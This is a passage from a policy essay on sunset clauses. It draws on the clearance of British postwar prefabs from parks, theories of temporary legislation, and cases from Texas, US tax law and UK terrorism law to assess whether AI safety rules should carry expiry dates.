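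The residents were divided. Some hung banners on their fences, and a photograph published by Historic England shows one that reads "Leave the estate alone". But 56 per cent of voters in a residents' poll chose redevelopment. Conservationists said that tenants, who did not expect the council to spend money on their existing homes, had little choice. That is a fair reason not to treat the poll as a judgement on the prefabs, but it does not mean that the majority wanted to stay, since living in a cold house with an uncertain future is a good reason to want a new one.

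Removing the estate has already taken longer than the ten years the government meant it to stand. The council approved a plan for 371 new homes in April 2011, and a legal challenge failed. The council originally expected the work to end by 2018, but its developer finished the third of four phases late, in February 2025, which delayed the last one. In late 2026 the arrangements for the remaining unlisted prefabs were still not final.

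### How many are left

There is no reliable count of the prefabs still standing. Historic England, citing the Prefab Museum, puts the number at around 8,000, of which about 30 are listed. In its own short history, the museum estimates that people still live in 1,000 to 2,000 of them, but says it does not know. The larger number may include bungalows that nobody lives in. Refurbished prefabs are also hard to count, because new cladding often makes them look like any other bungalow.

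The last official figures provide a rough check on these estimates. About 15,000 prefabs were in use in England and Wales in 1975 and 1,827 in Scotland in 1976, nearly 17,000 in all. If 8,000 remain, almost half of the prefabs in use then have lasted more than 45 years since. The number in England and Wales had previously halved in about four years. Clearance could have slowed that much, since by the mid-1970s councils had got rid of the prefabs they least wanted to keep, but the lower estimate fits the earlier trend better. Even if the higher estimate is right, about 95 per cent of the original 156,623 have gone.

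## Prefabs in parks had a legal deadline and the others had none

Most of the prefabs in those counts stood on ordinary sites, where they could stay as long as the council and the minister allowed. A smaller number stood in public parks and on other open spaces, under permissions that expired on a set date. In December 1953 an MP asked what the government would do with prefabs once people had lived in them for ten years. Ernest Marples, a junior housing minister, replied that a clause in a new housing bill dealt with those on open spaces and that there was "no statutory limit" for the rest (Hansard, 1953).

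The two groups are useful to compare because they had so much else in common. The government owned both and rented them to councils, which were trying to house people during the same shortage. They often stood in the same city. By June 1945, London's councils had found sites outside parks for 8,301 prefabs in the county and expected to put another 1,700 in parks, according to Hansard.

Ministers planned to put 7,000 to 8,000 prefabs in open spaces across Britain, about one in twenty of the total. The number actually built there may have been quite different. Lord Latham told the Lords in the same debate that London's allocation had grown, so it might need park sites for 4,700, but he doubted that its parks had room for even 1,700.

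By 1957 the rules for the two groups differed in several ways.

| | On open space | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to stand | Ended on a date | Had no end date |
| Keeping the houses longer | Took one ministerial order, then a new Act | Took no decision |
| Plan for rehousing the tenants | Compulsory from 1954 | Not compulsory |
| Sale to the council | Not on offer | Encouraged |

In March 1957 the housing minister, Henry Brooke, said he did not intend to sell councils the prefabs on open spaces. He pointed out that the circular offering prefabs for sale had already warned that those on open spaces would have to be removed (Hansard, 1957). Prefabs in parks therefore could not easily become ordinary council houses, although thousands of others did.

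### One extension for everyone

The first of the ten-year permissions could run until June 1955 and the last until June 1957. Parliament passed the *Housing Repairs and Rents Act 1954* before any of them had run its full term. The Act let the minister extend any permission still in force, until the end of 1965 at the latest.

The minister could make only one order extending each permission, and had to hold a local inquiry before extending one by more than five years. Every council with houses on open space also had six months to submit a plan for rehousing the tenants elsewhere. Once the minister approved the plan, the council was legally required to follow it. Parliament's change was equivalent to replacing the invented AI duty's plain sunset with one that could be renewed only once.

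In May 1954, peers debating the bill in the Lords used the prefabs in parks to argue about a different time limit. The bill allowed councils to patch up condemned slum houses and delay demolishing them for as long as they chose. Labour peers wanted to cap the delay at ten years. Lord Simonds, the Lord Chancellor, called a fixed limit unrealistic because some large cities had said they could not clear their slums in that time.

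Lewis Silkin had asked in 1945 for an assurance that ministers did not intend to extend the park limit. By 1954 he was a peer, and he admitted that the bill under debate extended it and that opponents could use this to argue that time limits were pointless. But Hansard (1954) records him saying that if Parliament extended a limit, it would do so "with our eyes open" and in the light of conditions at the time. Without a limit, the slums could simply stay. Earl Jowitt expected that whichever party was in power after nine years would ask for more time. He still wanted the limit because it would stop slow councils from assuming they could put the work off for ever. Lord Wolverton, who also supported a limit, had heard the objection that a maximum might become a minimum. The peers rejected the proposed limit by 53 votes to 24.

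The prefabs give Silkin's argument some support. Ministers had to ask Parliament for more time to keep prefabs in the parks, and in return Parliament got the rehousing plans and the inquiries. Parliament did not have to vote to keep the ordinary prefabs past their tenth anniversary. Their financing had also started to adjust to longer use. In February 1955 a speaker in the Commons expected "a great many" temporary houses to serve for twenty years or more, and described how a new bill would rearrange the repayment of over £50 million (Hansard 1955).

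Jowitt's argument about urgency looks weaker, at least for the early years. By February 1956, about eighteen months after the Act, the government had removed 100 prefabs from open spaces nationwide, little more than 1 per cent of the number planned, and none in Manchester (Hansard, 1956). Eric Johnson, the MP who had asked for the figures, warned that Manchester could not rehouse the tenants by 1965 without new land to build on. With nearly ten years left, most councils could still postpone the problem.

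### Wood Green's 56 bungalows

In 1957 the borough council of Wood Green, in north London, asked the government to let all councils keep their park houses beyond the new limit. Reginald Bevins, a junior minister, told the Commons that the housing minister opposed any further extension and had no plans for legislation. Joyce Butler, the MP for Wood Green, said it was unreasonable to make the council dismantle perfectly good houses during a shortage while ministers were encouraging other councils to buy their prefabs and house old people in them. Bevins replied that the houses on open spaces had been a temporary expedient, and that most of Wood Green's still had seven or eight years to run (Hansard, 1957).

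The deadline for 56 of the bungalows was much closer. The council had asked to keep them until August 1960, and the minister had agreed. The extension was probably short enough to avoid a local inquiry, but it used up the only order the 1954 Act allowed.

The council came to regret the date because the Rent Act 1957 was about to make it easier for landlords to evict some tenants. Wood Green estimated that up to 100 might face possession claims in October 1958, and Butler wanted to keep the 56 bungalows for elderly and disabled people who lost their homes. In June 1958 Brooke told her that things would turn out better than she feared, and that in any case he had "no power" to extend the permission without new legislation (Hansard (1958)).

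Butler tried again five weeks later. She pointed out that the minister and the council disagreed about how many families would become homeless, and asked him to review the matter in six months, when they would know the number. Brooke refused. "In general we want more public open space, not less," he said (Hansard, 1958).

Brooke may have been right about the number of homeless families, but his estimate prevailed over the council's because the permission would lapse if he did nothing. If the 56 bungalows had stood on an ordinary site, the council could have kept them without persuading him. An expiry date on an AI rule would have the same effect. If a regulator and a company disagreed in 2030 about whether a risk had passed, the side that wanted to keep the rule would have to win the argument before the rule expired.

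### The private route

Between Brooke's two answers to Butler, London got the power that Wood Green had wanted. It used a private Act, a law that a body such as a council asks Parliament to pass for its own purposes. UK Parliament's *London County Council (General Powers) Act 1958* (1958) became law on 7 July. One purpose listed in its preamble is to enable the council's permissions for housing on open spaces "to be further extended".

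The preamble lists many other purposes, from street improvements to the future of a cemetery chapel in Fulham. The item just before the one on open spaces extends another time limit, on the council's compulsory purchase powers. London already had a series of such Acts, including one from the previous year, so the council could add the parks to a bill it needed anyway. For a borough with 56 bungalows, a private bill would have been a lot of work for a small gain.

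London still did not get an automatic extension. Brooke said in March 1960 that the Act allowed him to extend the council's permissions, subject to a public inquiry. Four councils, including London's, had told him by then that they were having difficulty clearing their open spaces. He accepted that London's task was "substantial" but said the other three could manage if they were prepared to act "with vigour" (Hansard, 1960).

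Manchester also went to Parliament, and a private Act of 1962 allowed the prefabs in Broadhurst Park, Moston, to stay until 31 December 1965. This was the latest date the 1954 Act had offered every council. Manchester had presumably used its one order on a shorter extension, so it needed a new law to reach that date.

In December 1963 an MP asked for another extension for areas with special housing problems. Like Brooke, who had turned down a general extension in 1957 and 1958, the housing minister, Sir Keith Joseph, was reluctant to change the law for everyone. But he promised to consider what "the few local authorities concerned" had to say (Hansard, 1963).

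The last year was messy in Manchester. The council had to cut off services to each empty prefab before the works ministry could invite offers for it, and the ministry arranged demolition only if nobody wanted to buy it. In March 1965 Paul Rose, a local MP, complained that children had been hurt in derelict prefabs in Moston and that some prefabs had caught fire. The ministry knew of two fires but no injuries, according to Hansard (1965). A week later, 58 houses remained at another Moston site, Victoria Avenue East, and 38 of them were empty. The government admitted that buyers had paid for 31 of the empty houses but not collected them (Hansard, 1965). It is unclear whether that site was open space, but the same steps applied to houses on open space. It was unlawful for a house to stay after its permission expired, but somebody still had to remove it.

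In August Rose asked for more time for the tenants still living at Broadhurst Park. Robert Mellish, the junior housing minister, replied that neither the minister nor the council had the power to grant it (Hansard, 1965). Nobody except Rose had written to the ministry about the date, so it seems Manchester council was not asking for another extension.

In November 1965 Mellish told the Commons that Birmingham had asked for a general law to let its bungalows stay on public open space after the end of the year. The ministry had refused because such a law "would not be justified for a purely local problem", and had advised the council to seek a private bill instead (Hansard, 1965). The permission had 38 days left when Mellish gave this answer, which was very little time to get a bill through Parliament. It is unclear whether Birmingham tried to get one, or how long London used its own Act to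 keep houses in its parks.

At least one estate on park land, Excalibur in Catford, was still partly standing sixty years after the 1965 deadline. Its 189 bungalows alone amount to about 2.5 per cent of the prefabs planned for open spaces. London's private Act may have protected the estate at first. Councils could also use an older procedure to convert a park to housing permanently. As Willink had explained in 1945, they could provide equivalent land elsewhere or obtain a special order, though the order took a long time (Hansard).

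### How much the date achieved

The official counts do not separate the park prefabs from the rest, so they cannot show how many had gone by the end of 1965. The national totals show no obvious effect of the deadline either. Councils in England and Wales cleared about 8,200 prefabs a year between mid-1964 and September 1966, and about 9,400 a year from then until the count in Hansard (1968). If the deadline had caused most of the faster clearance, the rate should have fallen after it passed.

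The main evidence that the deadline mattered is how ministers and councils behaved. It was extended once for everyone, by up to ten years. After that, ministers refused to extend it again nationally, and a council that wanted more time had to make a case to Parliament. London and Manchester did so, while Wood Green and Birmingham asked for a general change and did not get one. At the end of 1965, roughly three-fifths of prefabs in England and Wales were still in use, and most of their landlords had never had to justify keeping them.

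The parks might have been cleared even without a deadline, because people defended them and the land had another use. Campaigners for commons and open spaces had approached the government before the 1945 bill reached the House of Commons. Brooke's remark about wanting more open space suggests that he would have refused Wood Green even with the power to agree. On this view, the houses were removed because people wanted the parks back, and the deadline only let them know when to expect it.

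This explanation is partly right, but it doesn't fit the ordinary sites well, because many of them also had another use waiting. Some were bombed plots that owners wanted to rebuild on, and others were land that councils had bought for permanent housing, yet prefabs often stayed on them well beyond ten years. Much of the open space was also less attractive than the word "park" suggests. Ministers had planned to use the edges of parks and land that had held anti-aircraft guns, some of it never laid out for visitors. These houses were also concentrated in London, Manchester and Birmingham, where building land was so scarce that clearing them should have been harder than elsewhere.

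Broadhurst Park gives another reason to doubt that its defenders could have had the prefabs removed without the legal deadline. By March 1970 the prefabs had gone, but Rose was still asking the government to clear the site and build a footpath (Hansard (1970)). The council had a duty to restore the land but faced no penalty for failing to do so. If local demand had been strong enough to remove the houses by itself, it should also have been strong enough to get a path built within four years. This is only one site, and the delay may have had more to do with money than with local feeling.

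The most likely explanation is that clearing the parks took both a legal deadline and people who valued open space. Those people gave ministers a reason to refuse more time, and the deadline meant that refusing was enough. On an ordinary site, a minister who wanted the land back would have had to order the removal and take the blame for it.

Whether an AI rule ends on its expiry date may therefore depend on who wants it to end. Companies that had to report safety tests would strongly oppose that duty, and when the date came, they would only need to stop a new law from passing. The duty would probably end on time even if it was still useful. A rule that the companies had come to like would be more likely to outlast its date, because nobody would be pressing for it to end.

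## Why legislatures renew temporary laws or let them lapse

Henry Brooke could clear Wood Green's bungalows from their park by declining to introduce a bill. Members of the first U.S. Congress noticed the same advantage in expiry dates when they debated import duties. James Madison wanted the law to expire, but some colleagues thought this unnecessary because a later Congress could repeal it. Elbridge Gerry argued that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block the repeal. Congress included an expiry date in the law.

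Gersen (2007) recounts this debate in *Temporary Legislation* as part of a general theory of what expiry dates do. In that theory, what happens if the legislature does nothing matters because passing any law takes so much effort. Other scholars dispute whether expiry dates do any good. Much of their work concerns taxes, so some of it would need adapting for AI safety rules.

### Three decisions on one rule

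An invented example shows how much the default can matter. Suppose three bodies must agree to change a law, as the House, the Senate and the president usually must in the United States. Each independently favours keeping an AI safety rule with probability 0.7.

In this example, three bodies must all agree to renew or repeal a rule, and each independently has a 0.7 chance of wanting to keep it. Without an expiry date, the rule ends only if all three want it gone, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so it survives with probability 0.973. With an expiry date, it survives only if all three want to keep it, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. The expiry date makes the rule likely to lapse, even though opinion is the same in both cases.

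Now suppose that companies, customers and officials have come to rely on the rule, and that this embedding raises the 0.7 to 0.9. With an expiry date, the rule now survives with probability 0.729, more than double the earlier figure. Without one, the probability rises only from 0.973 to 0.999. Embedding therefore improves a temporary rule's chance of survival far more than a permanent rule's, though a well-embedded temporary rule would still lapse more than a quarter of the time.

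Real legislatures are less tidy. The last three rows of the table return to 0.7 and change one assumption each.

| Assumption | Survives without an expiry date | Survives with an expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent decisions at 0.7 | 97% | 34% |
| Embedding raises 0.7 to 0.9 | over 99% | 73% |
| Half the time, all three bodies decide together | 84% | 52% |
| Two bodies can win over the third half the time | 88% | 56% |
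| The decision goes into a bill that must pass | 72% | 66% |

The bodies may reach the same decision because one party controls them all or because they respond to the same news. If they always agreed, the rule would survive with probability 0.7 under either default, so an expiry date matters most when power is divided.

Bargaining also narrows the gap. With an expiry date, exactly one of the three bodies opposes renewal 44 per cent of the time, and the other two may be able to win its support by offering something in return, often changes to the rule itself. When Congress renewed a terrorism insurance programme in 2005, for example, it raised the level of losses at which government help began. That programme would count as surviving in a simple tally of renewals, even though it had become less generous. The Mercatus Center also describes sunset reviews in U.S. states as a bargaining method,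 because they give legislatures more influence over what agencies do.

A body that would reject a long renewal may accept a short one. If three bodies must all agree, and each approves a one-year extension with probability 0.9, the rule gets its extra year with probability 0.729. Lasting five years would take five such extensions, and the chance of getting them all is only 0.21 if every decision is independent. A single five-year renewal would have a better chance, 0.343, if each body approved it with probability 0.7. In practice, the chance of getting all five extensions would be higher than 0.21, since mostly the same people vote each year and they seldom change their minds.

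The last row of the table covers a renewal inside a bill that legislators have to pass, such as a budget. The assumptions are that each body passes the whole bill with probability 0.98, whatever it thinks of the AI rule, and that a committee with a 0.7 chance of favouring the rule decides what the bill includes. A repeal can be put in the same bill, so the default hardly matters and whoever writes the bill has most of the power. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, describes how Congress treats the regular renewal of expiring tax breaks as an opportunity to attach other tax measures. London used the same method for its park permissions in 1958.

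An expiry date puts a rule on the legislature's agenda, whereas a permanent rule need not be discussed in any given year. Gersen cites research from 1992 in which expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 per cent of congressional committee chairs. Kysar considers this a drawback because time spent on old laws is not available for new ones. A crowded agenda also puts safety rules at risk, since a legislature that supports a rule may still run out of time to renew it.

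### Who defends the rule at the deadline

Some people who have adapted to a rule will not want to keep it, contrary to the assumption behind raising 0.7 to 0.9. Suppose that under the invented reporting duty, a developer spent £20 million on a testing laboratory and spends another £5 million a year running it. If the duty lapses, the company saves the £5 million a year but cannot recover the £20 million, so the money already spent does not by itself give it a reason to defend the duty.

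But a new rival would also have to build a laboratory. The company should lobby for renewal if keeping rivals out is worth more than £5 million a year to it, and should want the duty to end if it is worth less. A rule that costs a lot to start complying with but little after that will therefore tend to gain defenders among the companies it regulates, while a rule that costs as much in its fifth year as in its first will keep its opponents.

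Much of the cost of testing frontier AI recurs, because developers have to test each new model. Testing might deter a smaller company, but it is unlikely to deter a rival that can already afford to train such a model. The largest developers therefore have only a weak commercial reason to defend a testing duty, unless their customers value it, while firms that sell testing services have a much stronger reason.

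Psychology also helps temporary laws become embedded. Kysar cites research suggesting that people who stand to lose an existing benefit fight harder than those who would gain from a reform, and that a programme's original supporters are reluctant to admit a mistake. Both tendencies help a tax break survive, because its beneficiaries know what they would lose. But someone who avoided harm because an AI developer caught a fault in testing will probably never know it. If the testing rule lapsed, the people with a visible loss would be the testers and the regulator's staff, who are few and easy to accuse of protecting their jobs.

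Whether people adapt to a temporary rule depends partly on whether they expect it to be renewed. Gersen points out that companies may do the minimum if they expect a costly rule to lapse. Few people then depend on the rule at the deadline, which can make it more likely to lapse. If companies expect renewal, they adapt, which makes renewal more likely. *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* (Oh 2015) treats the expectations of sophisticated actors as just as important as whether legislators renew a law.

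The length of the term affects those expectations. Gersen argues that when a law has only three years to run, opponents have little reason to put effort into an early repeal, since blocking the renewal will be easier. When a law has ten years to run, people should at first behave much as if it were permanent. A longer term therefore gives a safety rule more time to become embedded, but it also gives opponents more reason to seek its early repeal.

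Past renewals do not make the next one certain. In its annual report for 2007, General Electric warned investors that a valuable tax provision was due to expire, though Congress had extended it on all four previous occasions. Kysar uses the warning to show how expiry dates disrupt planning. But *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (Fernandes Da Silva Ranchordas, 2015) argues that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary to keep laws in step with society, and so provide more certainty in the long run. This argument supports expiry dates that lead to real revision better than those that legislators routinely push back.

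Fagan (2013) argues in *After the sunset* that temporary laws also affect kinds of compliance that do not depend on enforcement, whereas earlier research assumed that their influence ended when they expired. If companies keep complying after a rule expires, its lapse does less harm, but the prospect of this also weakens the case for renewal, because opponents can argue that responsible companies will carry on anyway. Legislators cannot easily check that claim until the rule has expired, and the companies that stop may be those whose models most needed testing.

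### Paying for information, or just paying

The main argument for an expiry date is that lawmakers will know more when it arrives. Gersen expects the benefit to be greatest when the first decision is likely to be wrong, and adds that companies have more reason to be honest with legislators they know they will meet again. A company caught misleading a committee would suffer for it at the next renewal. *Law and the Limits of Government*, the book that contains *Short-to medium-term residual effects*, also lists getting information from lobbies among the reasons for passing temporary laws. Its other, more political reasons are to reduce public opposition and to leave later legislatures with the political damage of changing the tax code.

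Kysar doubts that repeated meetings make lobbyists more honest. The meetings may instead bring legislators closer to the industry, particularly when a rule affects a few companies a great deal and each member of the public very little. Gersen's own case study gives this doubt some support. Before Congress created the terrorism insurance programme in 2002, industry witnesses claimed that private insurers could readily cover natural disasters but not terrorism. But disaster insurance had relied on government help for decades, and insurers had been lobbying for a similar federal scheme for disasters. Gersen calls this "something of an embarrassment" for that part of the theory.

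The expiry date can also distort the evidence. Suppose legislators pass a three-year testing requirement to see whether it improves safety. Companies that expect it to lapse submit reports with little detail, the reports reveal few problems, and legislators conclude that the requirement achieved little. They may then end a rule that would have worked if companies had taken it seriously. Gersen thinks temporary laws produce better information when it comes from outside sources, such as scientific research, than from the behaviour of the people they regulate. An AI rule would therefore be a better experiment if independent researchers tested some of the same models.

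An expiry date sets a deadline for judging a rule but does not provide a comparison group, which even good outside evidence needs. Ranchordás (2021) argues in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* that poor design limits the internal validity of legal experiments, meaning how confidently anyone can attribute a result to the rule. If AI models become safer during a three-year term, the rule may be responsible, or developers may have found better training methods.

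Critics argue that expiry dates are better at raising money than at producing information. In *Shakedown at Gucci Gulch*, McCaffery and Cohen argue, in Kysar's summary, that Congress helps to create small groups with high stakes so that it can later extract contributions from them. The standard view, from which they start, is that such groups form on their own and then lobby Washington. Temporary tax breaks suit Congress's purpose because the beneficiaries have to return before each deadline. One lobbyist said that such provisions guaranteed "someone who will help pay the mortgage". A member of Congress replied, "I'd lose all my friends!" when asked why the tax breaks were not permanent.

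Interest groups should pay less for a temporary law, though. Suppose a law brings a company £1 million a year, and the company values each year's benefit at 95 per cent of the previous year's. A permanent version is worth £20 million to the company and a five-year version about £4.5 million. Gersen uses this kind of calculation to argue that interest groups will pay only for the benefits they expect, so a series of short deals need not cost them more than one long one. Kysar replies that U.S. law caps what a donor can give at any one time, which lets legislators collect more from repeated deals. Legislators could also threaten to repeal a permanent law, but that threat is weaker because they would have to pass the repeal.

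The quotations show that some people saw the arrangement as lucrative, but not how much money it raised. They also concern tax breaks, which companies pay to keep. A developer that dislikes a testing duty would instead be paying for it to end, and would need only one of the three bodies to refuse renewal. If each body has a 0.7 chance of approving renewal, the duty lapses about two-thirds of the time without any payment, so legislators have little to sell. They have more leverage once embedding has made renewal likely, because the duty would then probably not lapse unless the developer paid.

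Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, argues that Congress puts expiry dates on tax breaks to get around budget constraints, even though the breaks are really permanent law. Sponsors of an AI testing duty would have less reason to disguise a permanent rule as a temporary one, because the duty costs the government relatively little.

Kysar concludes that laws should normally have no expiry date. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that this argument is compelling for taxes but that Kysar applies it too broadly. The disagreement is smaller for AI, because Kysar's presumption against expiry dates is weaker for emergencies and experiments, and Gersen favours temporary laws most for newly recognised risks. Many AI safety rules could fit both descriptions.

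### Rules written in a crisis

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that lawmakers who regulate finance during a crisis know too little to do it well, so their rules need sunset clauses. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replies that public attention fades after a crisis while the industry stays organised. On this view, a sunset clause favours repeal because it schedules the decision for a time when the industry is likely to win. Both accept that politics in a crisis is unusual, but they disagree about whether it produces worse laws than ordinary politics.

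Romano's case starts with how hastily legislatures can act after a crisis. Research that Gersen cites suggests that people overestimate dangers that are recent or easy to picture, and Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A temporary law lets legislators act without committing themselves for long. But Kysar points out that people also underreact, because they tolerate familiar risks and resist paying now to avoid a loss later. This helps to explain the long fights over regulating lead, asbestos and cigarettes. Coffee's side can therefore argue that legislators normally do too little, and that a crisis may bring the law closer to the right level.

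This reply works less well when a hurried rule has the wrong target. For example, after an AI model helped someone carry out a cyberattack, legislators might require elaborate cyber tests and ignore other dangers. The rule would then be too strict about cyber risks and too weak on other dangers, and public support would not correct either mistake.

Romano's argument also requires bad permanent laws to be hard to remove, as the three-body example suggests they are. Kysar objects that Congress can repeal a law when the evidence changes. In 1993 Congress passed a law barring foreigners with HIV from entering the United States, and it removed the ban from the statute in 2008, after scientists had come to agree that such travel posed no health risk. Because the removal took fifteen years, the example supports Romano at least as much as Kysar.

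A second decision improves on the first only if lawmakers use what they have learned, and Gersen's evidence that they do is mixed. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little effect on hiring, but it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. Kysar adds that a lively debate at the deadline may reflect lobbying more than new information.

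Alexander Hamilton made an older argument in the *Federalist Papers* that competes with Coffee's point about attention. The U.S. Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Hamilton predicted that the opposition party would rouse the public whenever renewal came up. He was defending a limit on a power that the government might want to keep, and an unpopular army is easy to campaign against. But when a safety rule lapses, its supporters have to raise the alarm, even though nothing visible may happen that day.

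Romano's side could answer that the industry can still lobby under a permanent rule by turning to the agency that writes and enforces the details, where even fewer people are watching. This is a fair objection, since the real alternative to a lapsed rule may be a weakened rule rather than an intact one. But even a weakened rule gives the regulator staff and legal powers that it can use after the next accident.

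The two sides also differ over which mistake is worse. If a useful rule lapses, Romano's side can say that lawmakers are free to pass it again. Coffee's reasoning implies that they might not do so until another disaster. Experience during a rule's term may not help lawmakers much in judging whether it prevents severe but rare AI accidents. Suppose the chance of an accident is 5 per cent a year without a rule, and that a working rule would halve it. Three years without an accident would be 86 per cent likely if the rule did nothing and 93 per cent likely if it worked. After three such years, a legislator who initially thought the rule 50 per cent likely to work should raise that estimate to only 52 per cent. Opponents could still cite the lack of accidents as proof that the rule was unnecessary.

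For that kind of risk, Coffee's case against a plain sunset clause is the stronger one, but Romano's case for a compulsory review still holds, because a rule written in haste is likely to contain mistakes. A proposal that Senator Edward Kennedy introduced in 1979 suggests a way to require the review without the automatic expiry. As Gersen describes it, the president would have sent Congress recommendations on groups of agencies on a fixed schedule. If the committees did nothing for a year, each house would have had to vote on the recommendations. Congress never adopted a general review of this kind. An AI law could require a similar vote but keep the rule in force unless the legislature voted against it. Inaction by one body would then not end the rule, although a later legislature could still change the procedure.

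### What only the record can settle

There are theoretical reasons to expect embedding both to help a temporary rule and to create enemies, but theory cannot establish the size of either effect. Nor can anyone tell from the structure of a legislature whether the probability that a body will support the rule is 0.7 or 0.9, and small changes in that probability matter a great deal. If three bodies decide independently and all must support the rule, it is more likely than not to survive only when each body's probability of support exceeds about 0.79.

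Past renewal rates would help, but they are subject to selection bias. Fagan and Bilgel (2015) tested whether adding a sunset clause makes a bill more likely to become law. Legislators may also add one because the bill is already struggling, so a simple comparison would mix cause and effect. Renewal rates have a similar problem. If controversial laws are more likely to carry expiry dates, temporary laws will lapse more often partly because they had less support from the start. A high renewal rate could also mislead if it came mostly from tax breaks that Congress always meant to keep.

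Even an accurate rate would not show whether anyone had reconsidered the law. Quandt reports in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. A legislature that always renews its temporary laws at the last minute has in effect made them permanent, but any of them could still lapse if it missed a deadline.

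## What happened to sunset clauses in other fields

When a law reaches its expiry date, a legislature can renew it unchanged, renew it with changes, replace it or let it lapse. Counts of sunset clauses often record every outcome except a lapse as survival, which hides changes like those Congress made to the terrorism insurance programme in 2005.

### What the counts measure

In 1977 Texas gave most of its state agencies expiry dates. The Sunset Advisory Commission, made up mainly of legislators, reviews each agency before its date, and the agency closes unless the legislature votes to continue it. The commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) says legislators were responding partly to a public view of agencies as inefficient, intrusive and outdated. Its *What does “Sunset” mean?* reports that Texas has abolished 95 agencies since 1977, moving some functions of 53 of them to other agencies and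 closing the other 42 completely. Mulverhill's *The Texas Sunset Review Process* (2017) gave totals of 38 abolished and 46 consolidated, which suggests that mergers have recently outnumbered outright closures.

Those totals do not include the number of agencies that Texas reviewed and kept, so the results of a single session give a better idea of the renewal rate. In 2007 the legislature gave 14 of 17 agencies (82 per cent) an ordinary renewal, abolished one, abolished another but transferred its functions, and renewed the last for only two years, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 80th Legislature* (2007).

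Most of the changes that come from sunset reviews are not closures. For the 2025 session the Sunset Advisory Commission reviewed 13 bodies, and the legislature adopted 76 per cent of its recommendations on funding and legislation. The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 100 changes to statutes and 106 instructions to agency managers. It also gives the commission's own estimate of total savings since 1985, $1.1 billion. That is about $27 million a year, in a state that now spends more than $150 billion a year.

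The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank that favours smaller government, sees these changes as the problem. It argues that interest groups have used the renewal bills to enlarge government because the legislature has to pass them, and it wants the commission to focus on abolishing agencies. In its 2007 summary, the commission acknowledged that several bills went beyond removing waste and duplication into larger policy questions, which gives the complaint some support.

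A renewal that everyone needs can also become a bargaining tool. In 2017 Texas legislators ended their regular session without extending the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors. The leader of the state senate had refused to pass the routine extension unless unrelated bills also passed, including one on which toilets transgender people could use. Hardly anyone wanted to stop licensing doctors, and the legislature extended the board in a special session that summer, but the toilet bill failed.

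Colorado passed the first general sunset law for agencies in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1981. About a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs by 1990, partly because the required reviews took a lot of work and led to few agencies being closed.

The renewal rate was a questionable test of whether the reviews were worthwhile. Suppose a state reviews 100 agencies, of which 90 do useful work. A perfect review would renew those 90. A legislature that chose 90 at random would have the same renewal rate, but on average it would close nine useful agencies and keep nine useless ones. The rate also doesn't count problems that an agency fixes because it knows a review is coming. These fixes make renewal more likely, so an effective expiry date can produce a higher renewal rate than an ineffective one.

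In 1981 the US Congress created a tax credit for business research that would expire at the end of 1985. It renewed the credit more than a dozen times before making it permanent in December 2015. Some of those renewals came after the credit had lapsed. Congress usually backdated them, but it never covered July 1995 to June 1996. In 2014 dozens of tax breaks, including this one, stayed expired until 19 December, when Congress renewed them for that year only. They lapsed again 12 days later. A credit restored in December can reward research done in March, but it can have encouraged that research only if companies expected Congress to restore it.

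A provision like this can dominate a count of renewals. If one tax break wins 15 renewals and another law lapses at its first deadline, legislators have renewed 94 per cent of the time, but only half of the laws have survived. The first figure helps predict the next vote on a tax break with a long history. To predict what will happen to a new safety rule, a reader needs the share of laws that survived, preferably among laws facing their first deadline.

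In Australia, it is hard to decide what counts as the same rule. Under the *Legislation Act 2003*, most rules made by ministers and agencies expire about ten years after registration, although the Attorney-General can defer the date by up to two years. An agency that still needs a rule usually replaces it with a new version that has its own ten-year term. The new text may differ a great deal or hardly at all, so a count of expired rules would greatly overstate how much regulation had been removed.

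### Emergency powers and tax cuts that became permanent

The best-known sunset clauses are a poor sample of temporary laws, because people remember the ones that caused a fight. A licensing board that closes quietly, or a regulation that an agency reissues with a new date, rarely makes the news. Many of the famous laws also concern terrorism, crime or surveillance, where politicians have unusual reasons to fear a lapse. We therefore can't use the share of famous laws that survived to estimate an ordinary law's chances. Their histories are more useful for seeing who could stop a renewal and what consequences they would have faced for doing so.

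In November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which banned the Irish Republican Army, let the police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. The Act would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament renewed it, then replaced it with new Acts in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The Terrorism Act 2000 made many of the powers permanent.

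Labour voted against renewal for much of the 1980s and early 1990s, but it was in opposition, and a British government with a Commons majority can normally win such a vote. Police and port officers had built the powers into their everyday work, and no government wanted to risk giving them up shortly before another bombing. The regular votes occasionally mattered. In 1998 ministers let the power to exclude people lapse while renewing the rest.

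Britain's anti-terrorism Act of 2001, the model for the renewable version of the invented AI duty, had a different outcome. Three temporary sections of the Act allowed foreign terrorism suspects to be detained without trial. Parliament renewed them in 2003 and 2004. In December 2004, the country's highest court ruled that the detention was incompatible with human rights law. The ruling gave ministers the reason to change course, and the sections' expiry the following March gave them a deadline. That month, Parliament replaced the sections with control orders, which restricted suspects' movements without holding them in prison.

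In the United States, Congress cut income taxes in 2001 and 2003, with most of the cuts due to end after 2010. The Senate used a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a budget bill but makes permanent tax cuts difficult to include. The sponsors had never intended the cuts to be temporary. By 2010, most households that paid income tax would have owed more if the cuts ended, so Congress extended them for two years.

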